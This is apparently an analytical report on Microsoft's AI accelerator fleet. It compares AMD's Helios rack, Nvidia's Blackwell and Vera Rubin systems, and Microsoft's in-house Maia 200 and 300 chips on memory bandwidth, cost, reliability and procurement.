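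Memory bandwidth then limits the speed. To give every user one more token, the rack must read all the parameters once and each user's cache once:

time per token = (500 GB + number of users × 16 GB) ÷ memory bandwidth

With 1,000 users, the rack has to read 16,500 gigabytes. Helios needs at least 9.8 milliseconds for this, so each user gets at most 102 tokens a second. The calculation assumes that memory runs at its advertised speed and that arithmetic and communication take no extra time. The table gives the results for both racks, using Nvidia's current bandwidth.

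| Upper limits | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for each of 1,000 users | 102 | 85 |
| Total tokens per second, 1,000 users | 102,000 | 85,000 |
| Users when memory is full | 1,912 | 1,264 |
| Tokens per second for each user when full | 54 | 68 |
| Total tokens per second when full | 103,000 | 85,000 |

Filling the remaining memory on Helios lets Microsoft serve nearly twice as many users at once, but at a lower speed for each. Total output hardly rises, because the rack spends most of its time reading caches, and each new user adds another. Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* calls memory AMD's most defensible advantage and says that 50% more capacity "translates directly into serving economics". That overstates the benefit for a model of this size, because the gain in total output is about 20% and comes almost entirely from higher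 bandwidth. Capacity matters more with larger models, whose parameters fill a bigger share of the memory. With ten trillion parameters and both racks full, Helios would produce about a third more tokens than Vera Rubin.

The 15% lead in FP4 speed makes no difference in this example. Multiplying by a trillion parameters takes two trillion operations per token, so 103,000 tokens a second use only about 7% of the rack's FP4 peak.

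Real speeds would be lower. In one test of token generation, AMD measured 20 terabytes a second per accelerator instead of the advertised 23.3, which would reduce the Helios limits by about 14%. Most very large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a small part of the parameters. This speeds up generation for a single user, but 1,000 users together use nearly all the parameters, so the rack still has to read almost all of them.

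In the same example, one user alone on a Helios rack could get at most about 3,250 tokens a second. A hundred-layer model needs 200 exchanges per token, which leaves 1.5 microseconds for each. If Ethernet added one microsecond to each exchange, the speed would fall to under 2,000 tokens a second. With 1,000 users, the same delay would add only 2% to the time per token. The Ethernet design is therefore a weakness for services that sell very fast answers to a few users, but a minor one for serving many people at once.

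### AMD's claim of 30% more tokens per dollar

At the launch on 23 July, AMD (2026) claimed up to 30% more tokens per dollar than "the competitive solution", which the footnotes identify as the Vera Rubin NVL72. AMD modelled Helios running Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. It compared the result with figures Nvidia had published from modelling its own rack, rather than running the two racks side by side. The dollar figures come from what AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) calls an "hourly pricing projection" for the GPUs.

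Much of Helios's claimed 30% advantage in tokens per dollar seems to come from price. StorageReview reports that Helios was 10% to 15% ahead in tokens per second per GPU in AMD's tests. A 30% advantage per dollar would then require an hour on an MI455X to cost about 12% to 15% less than an hour on a Rubin. AMD may have combined results from different operating points, so this estimate is approximate. If it is right, Nvidia could remove about half of the advantage by lowering its price. Hourly market prices are a poor guide to Microsoft's costs, since Microsoft buys the racks and negotiates its own terms.

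AMD has since published a measurement from October, in which the MI455X ran DeepSeek-R1, another large open model, at 21,333 tokens a second per GPU. Peddie reports that AMD claimed up to 30% more throughput than Nvidia's official Vera Rubin result in MLPerf, an industry benchmark with common rules. This is a stronger claim than the one in July because the 30% no longer depends on price.

Still, AMD ran the test in its own laboratory and didn't submit the result to MLPerf, so it hasn't gone through the same process as Nvidia's. AMD also used the benchmark's offline mode, in which the machine has all the requests from the start and can process them in the most efficient order. Copilot users expect an answer within seconds, so an operator serving them has to use smaller batches. This reduces throughput, possibly by different amounts on the two racks.

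Nvidia says that Vera Rubin produces tokens at a tenth of the cost of the GB200 NVL72, its rack from two years earlier, and up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt. It used Kimi K2 Thinking with the same input and output lengths as AMD, but didn't include Helios in the comparison. Nvidia also claims up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on trillion-parameter models when customers add racks of its Groq 3 LPX chips, but that figure is for a larger and different system, and Nvidia labels it a projection.

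Helios probably matches Vera Rubin on large batches of inference, and may well be faster. AMD's test and the specifications both support this, particularly since Nvidia reduced Vera Rubin's memory bandwidth. The evidence that Helios delivers 30% more tokens per dollar is much weaker, because that figure depends on a price forecast and, for a buyer like Microsoft, on how much power each rack uses, which neither company has measured side by side.

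### Why a first rack is difficult to build

The scale-up network in Helios uses 10,368 pairs of copper wires, each carrying 200 gigabits a second. At that rate a signal weakens quickly, and after about a metre of cable and several connectors the receiver may be unable to tell the bits apart. AMD therefore uses retimers, chips that read the weakened signal and send out a clean copy. Shan and colleagues say that up to 85% of the connections need one, which comes to more than 550 retimers per rack. Nvidia's equivalent cabling uses none. Retimers cost money, consume power and need tuning when technicians first start the rack.

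Shan and colleagues attribute this to weakness in the part of AMD's chip that sends and receives the signals. AMD's engineers present retimers as a safety margin against ageing, temperature and variation between manufactured parts. Both explanations can be true, but Nvidia can do without retimers, which suggests that AMD had less margin to begin with.

The trays are also hard to assemble. AMD runs its fastest signals through loose "flyover" cables above the circuit boards, because signals weaken less in a cable than in a board. Each switch tray has 1,728 pairs of these wires to connect, and a fault is possible in each. Nvidia had trouble with similar cables in its GB200 racks and removed them from the compute trays of Vera Rubin, but by then it was too late for AMD to change its design. In July, Shan and colleagues described production of Helios as slow and reported problems with the reliability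 of the rear cabling. AMD says that the cables improve manufacturing yield. The problems didn't prevent delivery, since AMD said in November that customers had started their first racks quickly, though without saying how many racks needed repairs first.

Helios also uses another company's switch, Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, which was the only suitable one on sale when the rack went into production. Helios uses only 432 of the switch's 512 lanes, whereas Nvidia designed its own switch for a rack of 72 accelerators. Broadcom also supplies the retimers, and if it delivers late, AMD can't ship complete racks, however many accelerators it has. Microsoft is adding AMD to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, but doing so also exposes it to delays at Broadcom.

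Finally, a fault can affect many accelerators at once. The network tolerates faults fairly well, because every accelerator connects to all 12 switches and the hardware reroutes traffic automatically. Losing one link cuts an accelerator's scale-up bandwidth by about 3%, losing a switch cuts it by 8%, and losing a tray with two switches cuts it by 17%. In Nvidia's rack, losing one of the nine switch trays cuts it by about 11%. AMD replies that its rack has a third as many switch chips as Nvidia's, so fewer can fail.

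Memory faults are a particular concern for Microsoft. According to Shan and colleagues, the company skipped two generations of AMD accelerators after the MI300X, partly because the Samsung memory was unreliable. AMD says the MI455X is better at replacing faulty sections of memory while the chip is running.

A compute tray failure does more damage than a switch failure. If 72 accelerators share one copy of a model and the four in one tray stop, the whole copy stops, and the conversations in their memory are lost until the operator rebuilds the caches. This would happen often in a large fleet. If each tray failed once every three years, for example, 1,000 racks would lose about 16 trays a day.

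AMD lets operators limit the damage from a failed tray by dividing a rack into "virtual pods", groups of trays that the network isolates from each other. In the trillion-parameter example, three pods of 24 accelerators, each with its own copy of the model, would have room for 1,848 conversations instead of 1,912. Microsoft would give up about 3% of the rack's capacity, and a failed tray would interrupt a third of the users instead of all of them.

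## What Microsoft buys from Nvidia

The Helios racks will join a fleet made up mostly of Nvidia hardware. Neither Microsoft nor Nvidia publishes the number of Nvidia accelerators in Azure, but analysts' estimates, rental contracts and a few company statements show the scale. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's then-current Hopper chips in 2024. The same estimates, reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs as other big tech*, put Meta's purchases at 224,000, Amazon's at 196,000 and Google's at 169,000.

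### Blackwell and the Fairwater data centres

Nvidia introduced the 72-GPU rack with Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Microsoft began bringing the first version, the GB200 NVL72, online in Azure in late 2024 as a preview for selected customers. In October 2025 it announced the first large cluster of the improved version, the GB300, with more than 4,600 GPUs in 64 racks.

Microsoft's biggest Nvidia clusters are for training. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* traces their growth using the research firm's own data centre model. The first was in Iowa, where OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 GPUs. The next, in Arizona, grew to about 130,000 GPUs in four buildings, two of them filled with GB200 systems in 2025.

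Fairwater is Microsoft's name for the generation after that. According to SemiAnalysis, each Fairwater has a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage and a two-storey GPU building of about 300 megawatts. A GB300 rack uses 142 kilowatts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026). If all its power went to these racks, one GPU building could run about 2,100 of them, or about 150,000 GPUs, more than the whole Arizona site.

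Microsoft has announced Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta and connects them with dedicated fibre so that one training job can use both. Stacking the racks on two floors shortens the cables between them. The design suits training, which is much easier with identical machines. Any AMD racks at a Fairwater site would therefore probably form a separate cluster rather than sit among Nvidia's.

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that about 2 gigawatts of Microsoft's capacity served AI chips. GB300 racks need about 2 kilowatts per GPU and Hopper servers about 1.3, so that capacity would run roughly 1 million to 1.5 million accelerators. This estimate includes AMD's chips and Microsoft's own, but not those Microsoft rents elsewhere.

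### Vera Rubin

Converge Digest reported in March 2026 that Microsoft had brought up its first Vera Rubin NVL72 system. That system was presumably for testing, because Microsoft did not say it had "docked" its first Vera Rubin GPUs until its October earnings call, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Docked hardware has arrived at the data centre but may not do any work for weeks. A few days after the call, AMD said that Microsoft and other customers had their first Helios racks online, so the two rival racks reached Microsoft at about the same time.

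The amounts appear to be less equal. Nvidia said in January 2026 that Microsoft's future Fairwater sites would grow to "hundreds of thousands" of Vera Rubin superchips. Each superchip has two Rubin GPUs, so even 200,000 of them would mean 400,000 GPUs, or about 5,600 racks. Nvidia gave no completion date, and its statement is no more binding than AMD's "at scale". But Nvidia did give an order of magnitude, and AMD and Microsoft have not given one for Helios.

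### Bought, leased or rented

Microsoft gets Nvidia hardware for Azure by buying it directly, leasing it and contracting with other cloud companies. It mainly buys the machines in its own data centres directly. Microsoft reported $5.6 billion of finance leases in April to June 2026, out of $41 billion of capital expenditure. In a finance lease, the user records the asset as if it had bought it with borrowed money. Hood said these leases were mainly for large data-centre sites. Even if they had all been for chips, Microsoft would have bought outright nearly four fifths of the roughly $27 billion of short-lived assets it acquired that quarter. Finance leases rose to $7.4 billion in the following quarter, still a small part of total capital expenditure.

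Microsoft also rents Nvidia capacity from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI accelerators. They appeal to Microsoft because they have sites and power available sooner. By November 2025 Microsoft had committed more than $60 billion to them, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). The largest share, about $23 billion, was for the British company Nscale, which will provide about 200,000 GB300 chips in the UK, Norway, Portugal and Texas. BeBeez puts the Texas part at $14 billion and one of the Norwegian contracts at $6.2 billion.

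The table shows the main contracts as of late 2025. The amounts for CoreWeave and Lambda come from a deal summary carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The information on Iren's chips comes from *Microsoft's $60B Neocloud Bet*, a blog post by Introl, a vendor. These sources are weaker than the others.

| Company | Microsoft's commitment | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale | about $23 billion | about 200,000 GB300 |
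| Nebius | up to $19.4 billion | about 100,000 GB300 |
| CoreWeave | more than $10 billion | number not given |
| Iren | $9.7 billion | tens of thousands of GB300 |
| Lambda | more than $2 billion | number not given |

In April 2026, Converge Digest reported that Nscale would also provide Microsoft with more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs at Nscale's Norwegian campus.

More is known about the Nebius contract because Nebius described it in its annual report. According to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026), the contract runs for five years and commits Microsoft to pay up to $17.4 billion even if it doesn't use the GPUs. Microsoft must pay nearly $7 billion of this upfront, which helps Nebius fund the construction. The $19.4 billion in the table includes extra capacity that Microsoft can choose to take.

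The $17.4 billion rent works out to $174,000 for each of the 100,000 GPUs, or about $4 an hour for five years. TechRadar's *Microsoft just got its hands on 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips* cites estimates of about $3 million for a GB300 rack, or about $42,000 per GPU. The rent is about four times the hardware price, but it also covers the building, electricity, staff and financing. Microsoft would pay for most of those itself if it bought the racks, so only part of the difference is a premium for getting the capacity early.

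The contracts also make Microsoft less flexible. Hood told analysts in July that if demand weakened, Microsoft could slow its purchases of CPUs and GPUs. It can't cut spending that way on capacity it must pay for regardless of use. Even if Helios proves cheaper to run, Microsoft will still owe Nebius for its GB300s until the contract ends.

Microsoft uses some of this rented capacity for its own work, for which it could choose any chip. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with neoclouds like Nebius, CoreWeave* says the Nebius machines are for internal teams building language models and a consumer assistant, while Microsoft keeps its own data centres mainly for paying customers. No outside customer required Nvidia for that internal work, but Nvidia machines were what the neoclouds had to offer.

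### Why counts of Microsoft's chips miss rented ones

Analysts usually assign a chip to the company that buys it, so they count a GB300 in a Nebius data centre as Nebius's even if only Microsoft uses it. Estimates based on the power of Microsoft's own sites, like the one above, also leave out such chips.

Microsoft's capital expenditure includes only some of the capacity it rents. Under American accounting rules, a lease that covers most of an asset's useful life is normally a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capital expenditure. A shorter lease is an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out. A contract for a computing service that doesn't give Microsoft control of particular machines isn't a lease. An analyst asking a question on the January call put the accounting life of Microsoft's hardware at six years, according to the summary in Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.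 A five-year lease of specific GPUs would cover 83% of that, so it could well count as a finance lease.

Some of these contracts probably do count, since Hood blamed late deliveries of rented capacity when she lowered the 2026 forecast in October. Microsoft doesn't say which ones. The rental contracts with known chips are all for Nvidia, so AMD's share of the chips Microsoft buys will be higher than its share of the machines Microsoft uses.

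### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

A large customer can determine which chips Microsoft uses. On 18 November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced an agreement in which Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure and to contract for up to a gigawatt more. Anthropic's commitment would initially be for up to a gigawatt of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Nvidia and Anthropic would also work together to make Anthropic's models run better on Nvidia's chips and to adapt future chips to those models. Microsoft gained Anthropic's Claude models for Foundry and kept them in its Copilot products.

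At Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts, a gigawatt would power about 400,000 GPUs, six times the low estimate for Microsoft's entire Helios order.

Anthropic has no technical need to rely on Nvidia, because it already runs its models on Google's and Amazon's own chips. AMD has also announced up to 2 gigawatts of accelerators for it. The choice of Nvidia for Azure looks like part of the deal, since Nvidia was investing in Anthropic and would get some of that money back when Microsoft bought the racks. The word "initially" allows for other chips later. The $44.9 billion in Anthropic's share prospectus doesn't show which chips the money will pay for.

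OpenAI's commitment is much larger and less specific. In October 2025 it contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The public description mentions services but not chips. Microsoft already runs OpenAI models on Maia 200, so it has some freedom over the hardware that serves them. For training, though, Microsoft has been filling Fairwater, which SemiAnalysis describes as a set of clusters for OpenAI, with Nvidia systems.

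According to Statementdog's summary, Microsoft said in January that most of its GPU contracts with customers cover the hardware's whole useful life, which protects Microsoft from being left with unwanted machines. An Nvidia rack reserved for a customer today will probably still be serving that customer in 2031. AMD therefore has little chance of replacing installed Nvidia racks, though it can win a share of new capacity.

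### How purchases divide between Nvidia, AMD and Maia

Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips and about 96,000 of AMD's MI300 accelerators, and installed about 200,000 of its own first-generation Maia chips. By unit count, that is 62% Nvidia, 12% AMD and 26% Maia. Of the GPUs Microsoft bought, 83% were Nvidia's and 17% were AMD's. Omdia based its estimates on companies' published spending, server shipments and information from suppliers.

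Counting units gives very different chips equal weight. AMD's MI300X, for example, has 192 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia's H100 has 80. A count of installed chips also doesn't show how much Microsoft used them. Nvidia's share of spending would probably be higher than its share of units, because it charged more per chip.

The 2024 split is also a poor guide to 2026. Microsoft skipped the next two generations of AMD accelerators, as Shan and colleagues reported, so AMD's share of its GPU purchases probably fell in 2025. The Helios deal may only return that share to its 2024 level.

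For the coming years, electrical power is a better basis for comparison than unit counts, because it seems to be Microsoft's scarcest resource. The table converts the known plans into power, using 142 kilowatts for a GB300 rack, 180 for a Vera Rubin rack, 225 to 245 for a Helios rack and 167 for a rack of 96 Maia 300s, the chip Microsoft plans to introduce in 2027.

| Plan | Accelerators | Power |
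|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300s rented from Nscale and Nebius | about 300,000 | 0.6 GW |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin in Fairwater sites | at least 400,000 | at least 1 GW |
| AMD Helios | 65,000 to 200,000 | 0.2 to 0.7 GW |
| Microsoft Maia 300, in 2027 | 300,000 to 1 million | 0.5 to 1.7 GW |

The range for Maia 300 comes from two reports. Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia*, wrote in August that Microsoft was seeking manufacturing capacity for more than 300,000 chips in 2027. In October, Reuters reported that Microsoft might deploy more than a million. The Helios range uses the July estimates, and the order could exceed 200,000 GPUs.

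These plans cover different periods, and some are much firmer than others. The Nvidia rows leave out all the Blackwell racks Microsoft buys for itself, so they understate Nvidia's share. Even so, Helios is probably the smallest of the four plans. If Microsoft gets close to a million Maia 300s, its own chip will take far more work away from Nvidia than AMD will.

### Why Nvidia remains the default

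Microsoft says it chooses chips by how much performance they deliver for the money. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said in October 2025 that Nvidia had offered the best price-performance so far, but that he would consider anything to meet demand, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft's CTO Hopes to Swap Most AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, which quotes The Register. In July 2026 Hood also said Microsoft was looking for "the best price performance on silicon", including its own. If these statements are accurate, Nvidia holds its position because its chips have been the best value, and could lose it if other chips become better value.

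That is believable for inference in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft plans to make Maia the main hardware for running AI in those products from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026), so it isn't buying from Nvidia out of habit. McCallion (2026), in *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative*, sees the plan as a move away from Nvidia for at least some of Microsoft's systems.

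Price-performance explains less of Microsoft's choice of chips for training. The Straits Times describes Nvidia's hold on training chips as a "near-lock", and Microsoft plans to use Helios and Maia 200 for inference, not to challenge Nvidia in training. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of accelerators for months, and a fault in the software or network can stop all of them. Only a large discount on the racks would justify that risk on a system with no record at this scale.

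Microsoft has also spent years adapting its operations to Nvidia's machines. In the financial year to June 2026, it nearly halved the time it takes to put new GPUs into use after they arrive in its largest regions. For GB300s, it cut this time by about another 20% in the following quarter. Its engineers also got 30% more tokens from each GPU running GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Only some of this experience will carry over to AMD. While Azure is short of capacity, a month's delay in getting a rack working costs Microsoft a month of revenue from that rack, which a comparison of purchase prices leaves out.

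Customers whose own software relies on CUDA often ask for Nvidia by name. Microsoft could offer them a lower price to switch to AMD, but it has little reason to because it already has more demand than it can serve.

Nvidia's other advantage is that it has delivered in volume sooner. Microsoft had its first GB200 racks running nearly two years before AMD shipped a comparable system, and filled buildings with them while AMD caught up. This advantage has shrunk with the current generation, since the first Helios and Vera Rubin racks arrived within weeks of each other, but AMD has not yet shown that it can deliver thousands more.

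## Microsoft's own accelerator, Maia 200

### Why a cloud company designs a chip

Microsoft can design its own accelerator and pay TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, to make it, instead of buying one from Nvidia or AMD. This avoids the vendor's profit margin, which is large on Nvidia's chips. Microsoft can also fit the chip to the models it knows it will run and leave out what they don't need, whereas Nvidia sells the same GPU to customers who train models, run them or simulate the weather.

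In return, Microsoft has to pay for the design: the engineers, the test chips and the software for programming the accelerator. These cost about the same whether it makes ten thousand chips or a million. The number of chips it needs to break even is:

break-even number = design cost ÷ (r × V − C)

V is the lifetime cost of one bought accelerator, including power and its share of the rack. C is the same cost for one in-house chip, excluding the cost of designing it. The in-house chip may be slower, so r is the fraction of the bought accelerator's work that it can do.

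Microsoft hasn't published these figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose V is $65,000, C is $30,000 and r is 0.6. Each in-house chip then does work that would cost $39,000 on bought hardware, so it saves $9,000. If the design cost $2 billion, Microsoft would need about 222,000 chips to recover it. If the vendor cut its price so that V fell by 10%, the saving would shrink to $5,100 and the break-even number would rise to about 392,000. If the vendor instead released a chip a third faster at the same cost, r would fall to 0.45 and Microsoft would lose $750 on every chip.

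Delays are therefore a serious problem, because a late chip has to compete with a newer GPU than its designers planned for. Microsoft also has to pay for a new design with each generation.

### The Maia 200 chip

Maia 200 is a single piece of silicon of about 820 square millimetres, according to ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That is close to the largest piece that chipmaking equipment can print. TSMC's 3-nanometre process fits more than 140 billion transistors into it and uses less energy per operation than older processes. The arithmetic units sit in four clusters of nine or ten tiles. The design includes spare tiles, so Microsoft can still use a chip with a few faulty ones, which lowers the average cost.

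The chip's peak speed is just over 10 petaflops in FP4 and just over 5 in FP8, but only 1.27 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. Microsoft gave up 16-bit speed because inference mostly doesn't need it. A program can mix formats, for example by storing the model's parameters in FP4 and the numbers that represent the user's text in FP8, which preserves more accuracy.

Maia 200 has six stacks of HBM3e, the generation of memory before the one in Helios, which hold 216 gigabytes and deliver 7 terabytes a second. An MI455X has twice the capacity, and Maia 200 has only 30% of its bandwidth. Since token generation depends mainly on reading memory, one Maia 200 can't match one MI455X at it, and Microsoft has to make up for this with lower cost and power use per chip.

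Another 272 megabytes of faster memory sit on the chip. This is far too small for a large model, but it can hold the blocks of data that the chip is working on, so the chip doesn't have to send intermediate results out to the HBM and fetch them back. Software decides what to keep in this memory, whereas most processors use a cache, where the hardware decides. Microsoft's technical paper on the chip, *Maia 200* (Xu, Heddes and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the extra circuits a cache needs account for 30% to 35% of its area and energy.

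The software can do this because a language model reads its parameters in nearly the same order for every token. A control program queues instructions in advance to copy a block of parameters into a tile, multiply it, and pass on the result. Each instruction waits for a signal that its data has arrived. While the arithmetic unit multiplies one block, a separate copying engine fetches the next, so that ideally neither has to wait. The drawback is that engineers have to tune their code closely to this chip.

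The chip draws up to 750 watts. It needs liquid cooling, but a heat exchanger next to the rack lets Microsoft install it in a data centre that has only air cooling. Dighe and Levin (2026), in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, add that the racks follow the same power and mechanical standards as Azure's GPU systems. Microsoft, which is short of suitable data centres, can therefore use Maia 200 in older buildings that couldn't take a Helios rack of more than 200 kilowatts.

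### Trays and clusters

A tray holds four Maia 200 chips, and a rack holds twelve trays, or 48 chips. Each chip has 28 built-in network ports that run at 400 gigabits a second, so it needs no separate network cards. Twenty ports connect directly to the other three chips in the tray, and eight connect to Ethernet switches.

If engineers split a model among the four chips in a tray, the chips exchange data within each layer over their direct links, not through a switch. The four chips have 864 gigabytes of memory in total. A trillion-parameter model in FP4 fits in one tray and leaves room for 22 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, the same number as on two MI455Xs.

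A cluster can have up to 6,144 chips in 128 racks. Microsoft calls the whole cluster one scale-up network, but the connections outside the tray are much slower than those in Helios. Each Maia 200 can send 0.4 terabytes a second through the switches, while each MI455X can send 1.8 to the rest of its rack. The rate drops to about 0.13 terabytes a second between Maia racks if every chip sends at once. This would severely limit training, but in inference most of the heavy traffic can stay within the tray.

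Xu and colleagues put the delay for a small message through the switches at about 4 microseconds. Even if all 200 exchanges in a hundred-layer model took that long, they would add only 0.8 milliseconds to each token, and the paper gives 20 to 30 milliseconds per token as a typical target. Standard Ethernet is therefore fast enough for this purpose. It also lets Microsoft choose among several switch suppliers. The network makes up less than 20% of the system's cost.

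### From Maia 100 to Maia 300

Microsoft announced Maia 100, its first in-house AI accelerator, in November 2023. It said the chip would run Copilot and the Azure OpenAI service and also train models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator, claiming better performance per dollar*. At the time, SemiAnalysis expected that Nvidia would still supply most of Microsoft's AI hardware for some years.

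Microsoft never made Maia 100 generally available for customers to rent, according to NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200*. Omdia estimated that Microsoft had installed about 200,000 of the chips by the end of 2024, but they weren't necessarily in heavy use, and Maia 100 was poorly suited to large language models. It had 64 gigabytes of memory, less than the 80 on Nvidia's H100, and read it at 1.8 terabytes a second. Together, 200,000 Maia 100s have about as much memory bandwidth as 51,000 Maia 200s.

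The second generation was late. In June 2025, The Information reported that mass production had slipped by at least six months, into 2026, after design changes and staff departures, and that the chip would probably fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell. Microsoft later said that it had gone from the first working chip to the first installed rack in less than half the time of comparable programmes. This is consistent with the report, because Microsoft counted only the time after the design was finished and TSMC had made a chip.

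Microsoft launched Maia 200 on 26 January 2026. The chips were then running near Des Moines, Iowa, and Microsoft planned to add a site near Phoenix, Arizona. Developers could apply to try the programming tools, which include a simulator. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) said it wasn't clear when Azure customers could use the chips. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200, its 'powerhouse' accelerator* described wider access as "coming soon".

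Xu and colleagues report that Maia 200 was in production use by August, including in clusters smaller than the maximum of 6,144 chips. In July Microsoft said only that the deployment "continues to scale". It hasn't published the number of chips deployed, so outsiders can't work out whether Maia 200 has recovered its design cost.

The successor, Maia 300, is due in data centres in 2027. Borkar and Dighe announced it on 12 October in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (2026). It is part of Microsoft's plan to make Maia the main inference hardware for its own products, and that plan now covers several gigawatts of chips. Peddie points out in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (2026) that the company hasn't said what share of its AI work the chips will do, or named any outside customers.

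Each Maia 300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and reads it at 18 terabytes a second, more than 2.5 times as fast as Maia 200. *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) puts this bandwidth about 20% below that of Nvidia's Rubin. The gap is 6% if measured against the lower bandwidth Nvidia now lists for Rubin. A rack holds 96 chips instead of 48, and Microsoft says it produces up to seven times as many tokens. The extra chips and faster memory account for a factor of five, so the rest would have to come from other changes, such as more compact number formats.

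If reports of 300,000 to more than a million chips in 2027 are right, Microsoft could spread the design cost of Maia 300 over a large volume. In the invented example, 300,000 chips would be enough to break even, but not if the vendor cut its price by 10%.

### Is Maia 200 really 30% better value?

At launch, Microsoft claimed that Maia 200 had 30% better performance per dollar than "the latest generation hardware in our fleet today", but didn't name that hardware. Another Microsoft page compares it, more vaguely, with "existing systems".

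Microsoft's fleet in January included Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, AMD's MI300X, and Microsoft's own Maia 100. NAND Research pointed out that a comparison with Maia 100 would be of little practical use. "Latest generation" most naturally refers to the GB300, which Azure had been running in a large cluster since October 2025. It can't mean Helios or Vera Rubin, because when Nadella repeated the claim in almost the same words in July, he went on to describe both racks as systems Microsoft had yet to deploy.

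The August paper instead claimed, based on internal data, that Maia 200 cost 30% less and used 15% less energy than any other accelerator in the fleet. If that means 30% less for the same work, Microsoft gets 43% more work per dollar, not 30%. Microsoft may have improved the software since the earlier figure, or the paper may have restated that figure loosely.

Neither source specifies which models Microsoft ran, how quickly users got their answers, or whether the cost includes designing the chip. The design cost could matter a great deal. In the invented example, Maia is exactly 30% better value before that cost is included, but spreading it over 100,000 chips would add $20,000 to each one and make Maia worse value than the bought accelerator.

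Memory bandwidth gives a rough way to check the claim against the newer racks. Microsoft hasn't given the power of a full Maia 200 rack, but its figures for Maia 300 allow an estimate. Peddie reports that a Maia 300 rack draws up to 167 kilowatts, produces up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack and does over 2.5 times as much work per watt. This implies about 60 kilowatts for Maia 200. The power figures for Maia 200 and Vera Rubin in the table are both estimates.

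| Rack | Accelerators | Memory bandwidth | Power | Bandwidth per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 576 TB/s | 142 kW | 4.1 TB/s |
| Maia 200 | 48 | 336 TB/s | about 60 kW | 5.6 TB/s |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 1,680 TB/s | 225–245 kW | 6.9–7.5 TB/s |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,400 TB/s | about 180 kW | 7.8 TB/s |
| Maia 300 | 96 | 1,728 TB/s | 167 kW | 10.3 TB/s |

Maia 200 has nearly 40% more memory bandwidth per kilowatt than the GB300, so an advantage over Blackwell is believable. But Helios has roughly a quarter to a third more bandwidth per kilowatt than Maia 200, and Vera Rubin has nearly 40% more.

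The result for cost is similar. At prices reported in the press, about $3 million for a GB300 rack and $5 million to $5.5 million for a Helios rack, Helios provides about 60% to 75% more bandwidth per dollar than the GB300. Maia 200's claimed lead over its comparison hardware is only 30%. Vera Rubin would also overtake Maia 200 unless a Vera Rubin rack cost more than about $5.6 million. Including electricity costs would change little, because Helios's power use per accelerator exceeds the GB300's by about the same factor as its price.

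Maia 200 has probably lost its lead in value to the new racks, at least for generating tokens from large models, though these prices are uncertain and bandwidth doesn't directly measure token output. Microsoft has no reason to switch off its Maia 200 chips, because it has already paid for them and can't meet demand. The comparison matters more for Microsoft's next purchases, for which the relevant in-house chip is Maia 300.

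### The claims about energy

Nadella said in July that Microsoft was getting 40% better performance per watt when it ran its MAI models on Maia 200, but he didn't say compared with what. Microsoft develops these models together with the chip, so its engineers can choose layer sizes and number formats that suit Maia. OpenAI's models may gain less, because OpenAI also has to run them efficiently on other companies' accelerators.

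By October Microsoft was making a larger claim, that Maia 200 produced 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as GPU-based systems for AI features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork, a Copilot tool for multi-step tasks (Yahoo Finance, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reveals Maia 300 AI Chip As It Works To Reduce Dependence*, 2026). The paper's 15% energy saving means only about 18% more work for the same energy. The difference could come from the choice of workload or from a comparison with older GPUs, which would be easier to beat.

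For Maia 300, Microsoft claims 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". This fits the bandwidth figures fairly well, since Maia 300 has about a third more bandwidth per kilowatt than Vera Rubin. But the chip won't enter production use until 2027, and practitioners have questioned the claim, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026).

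### What the measurements show

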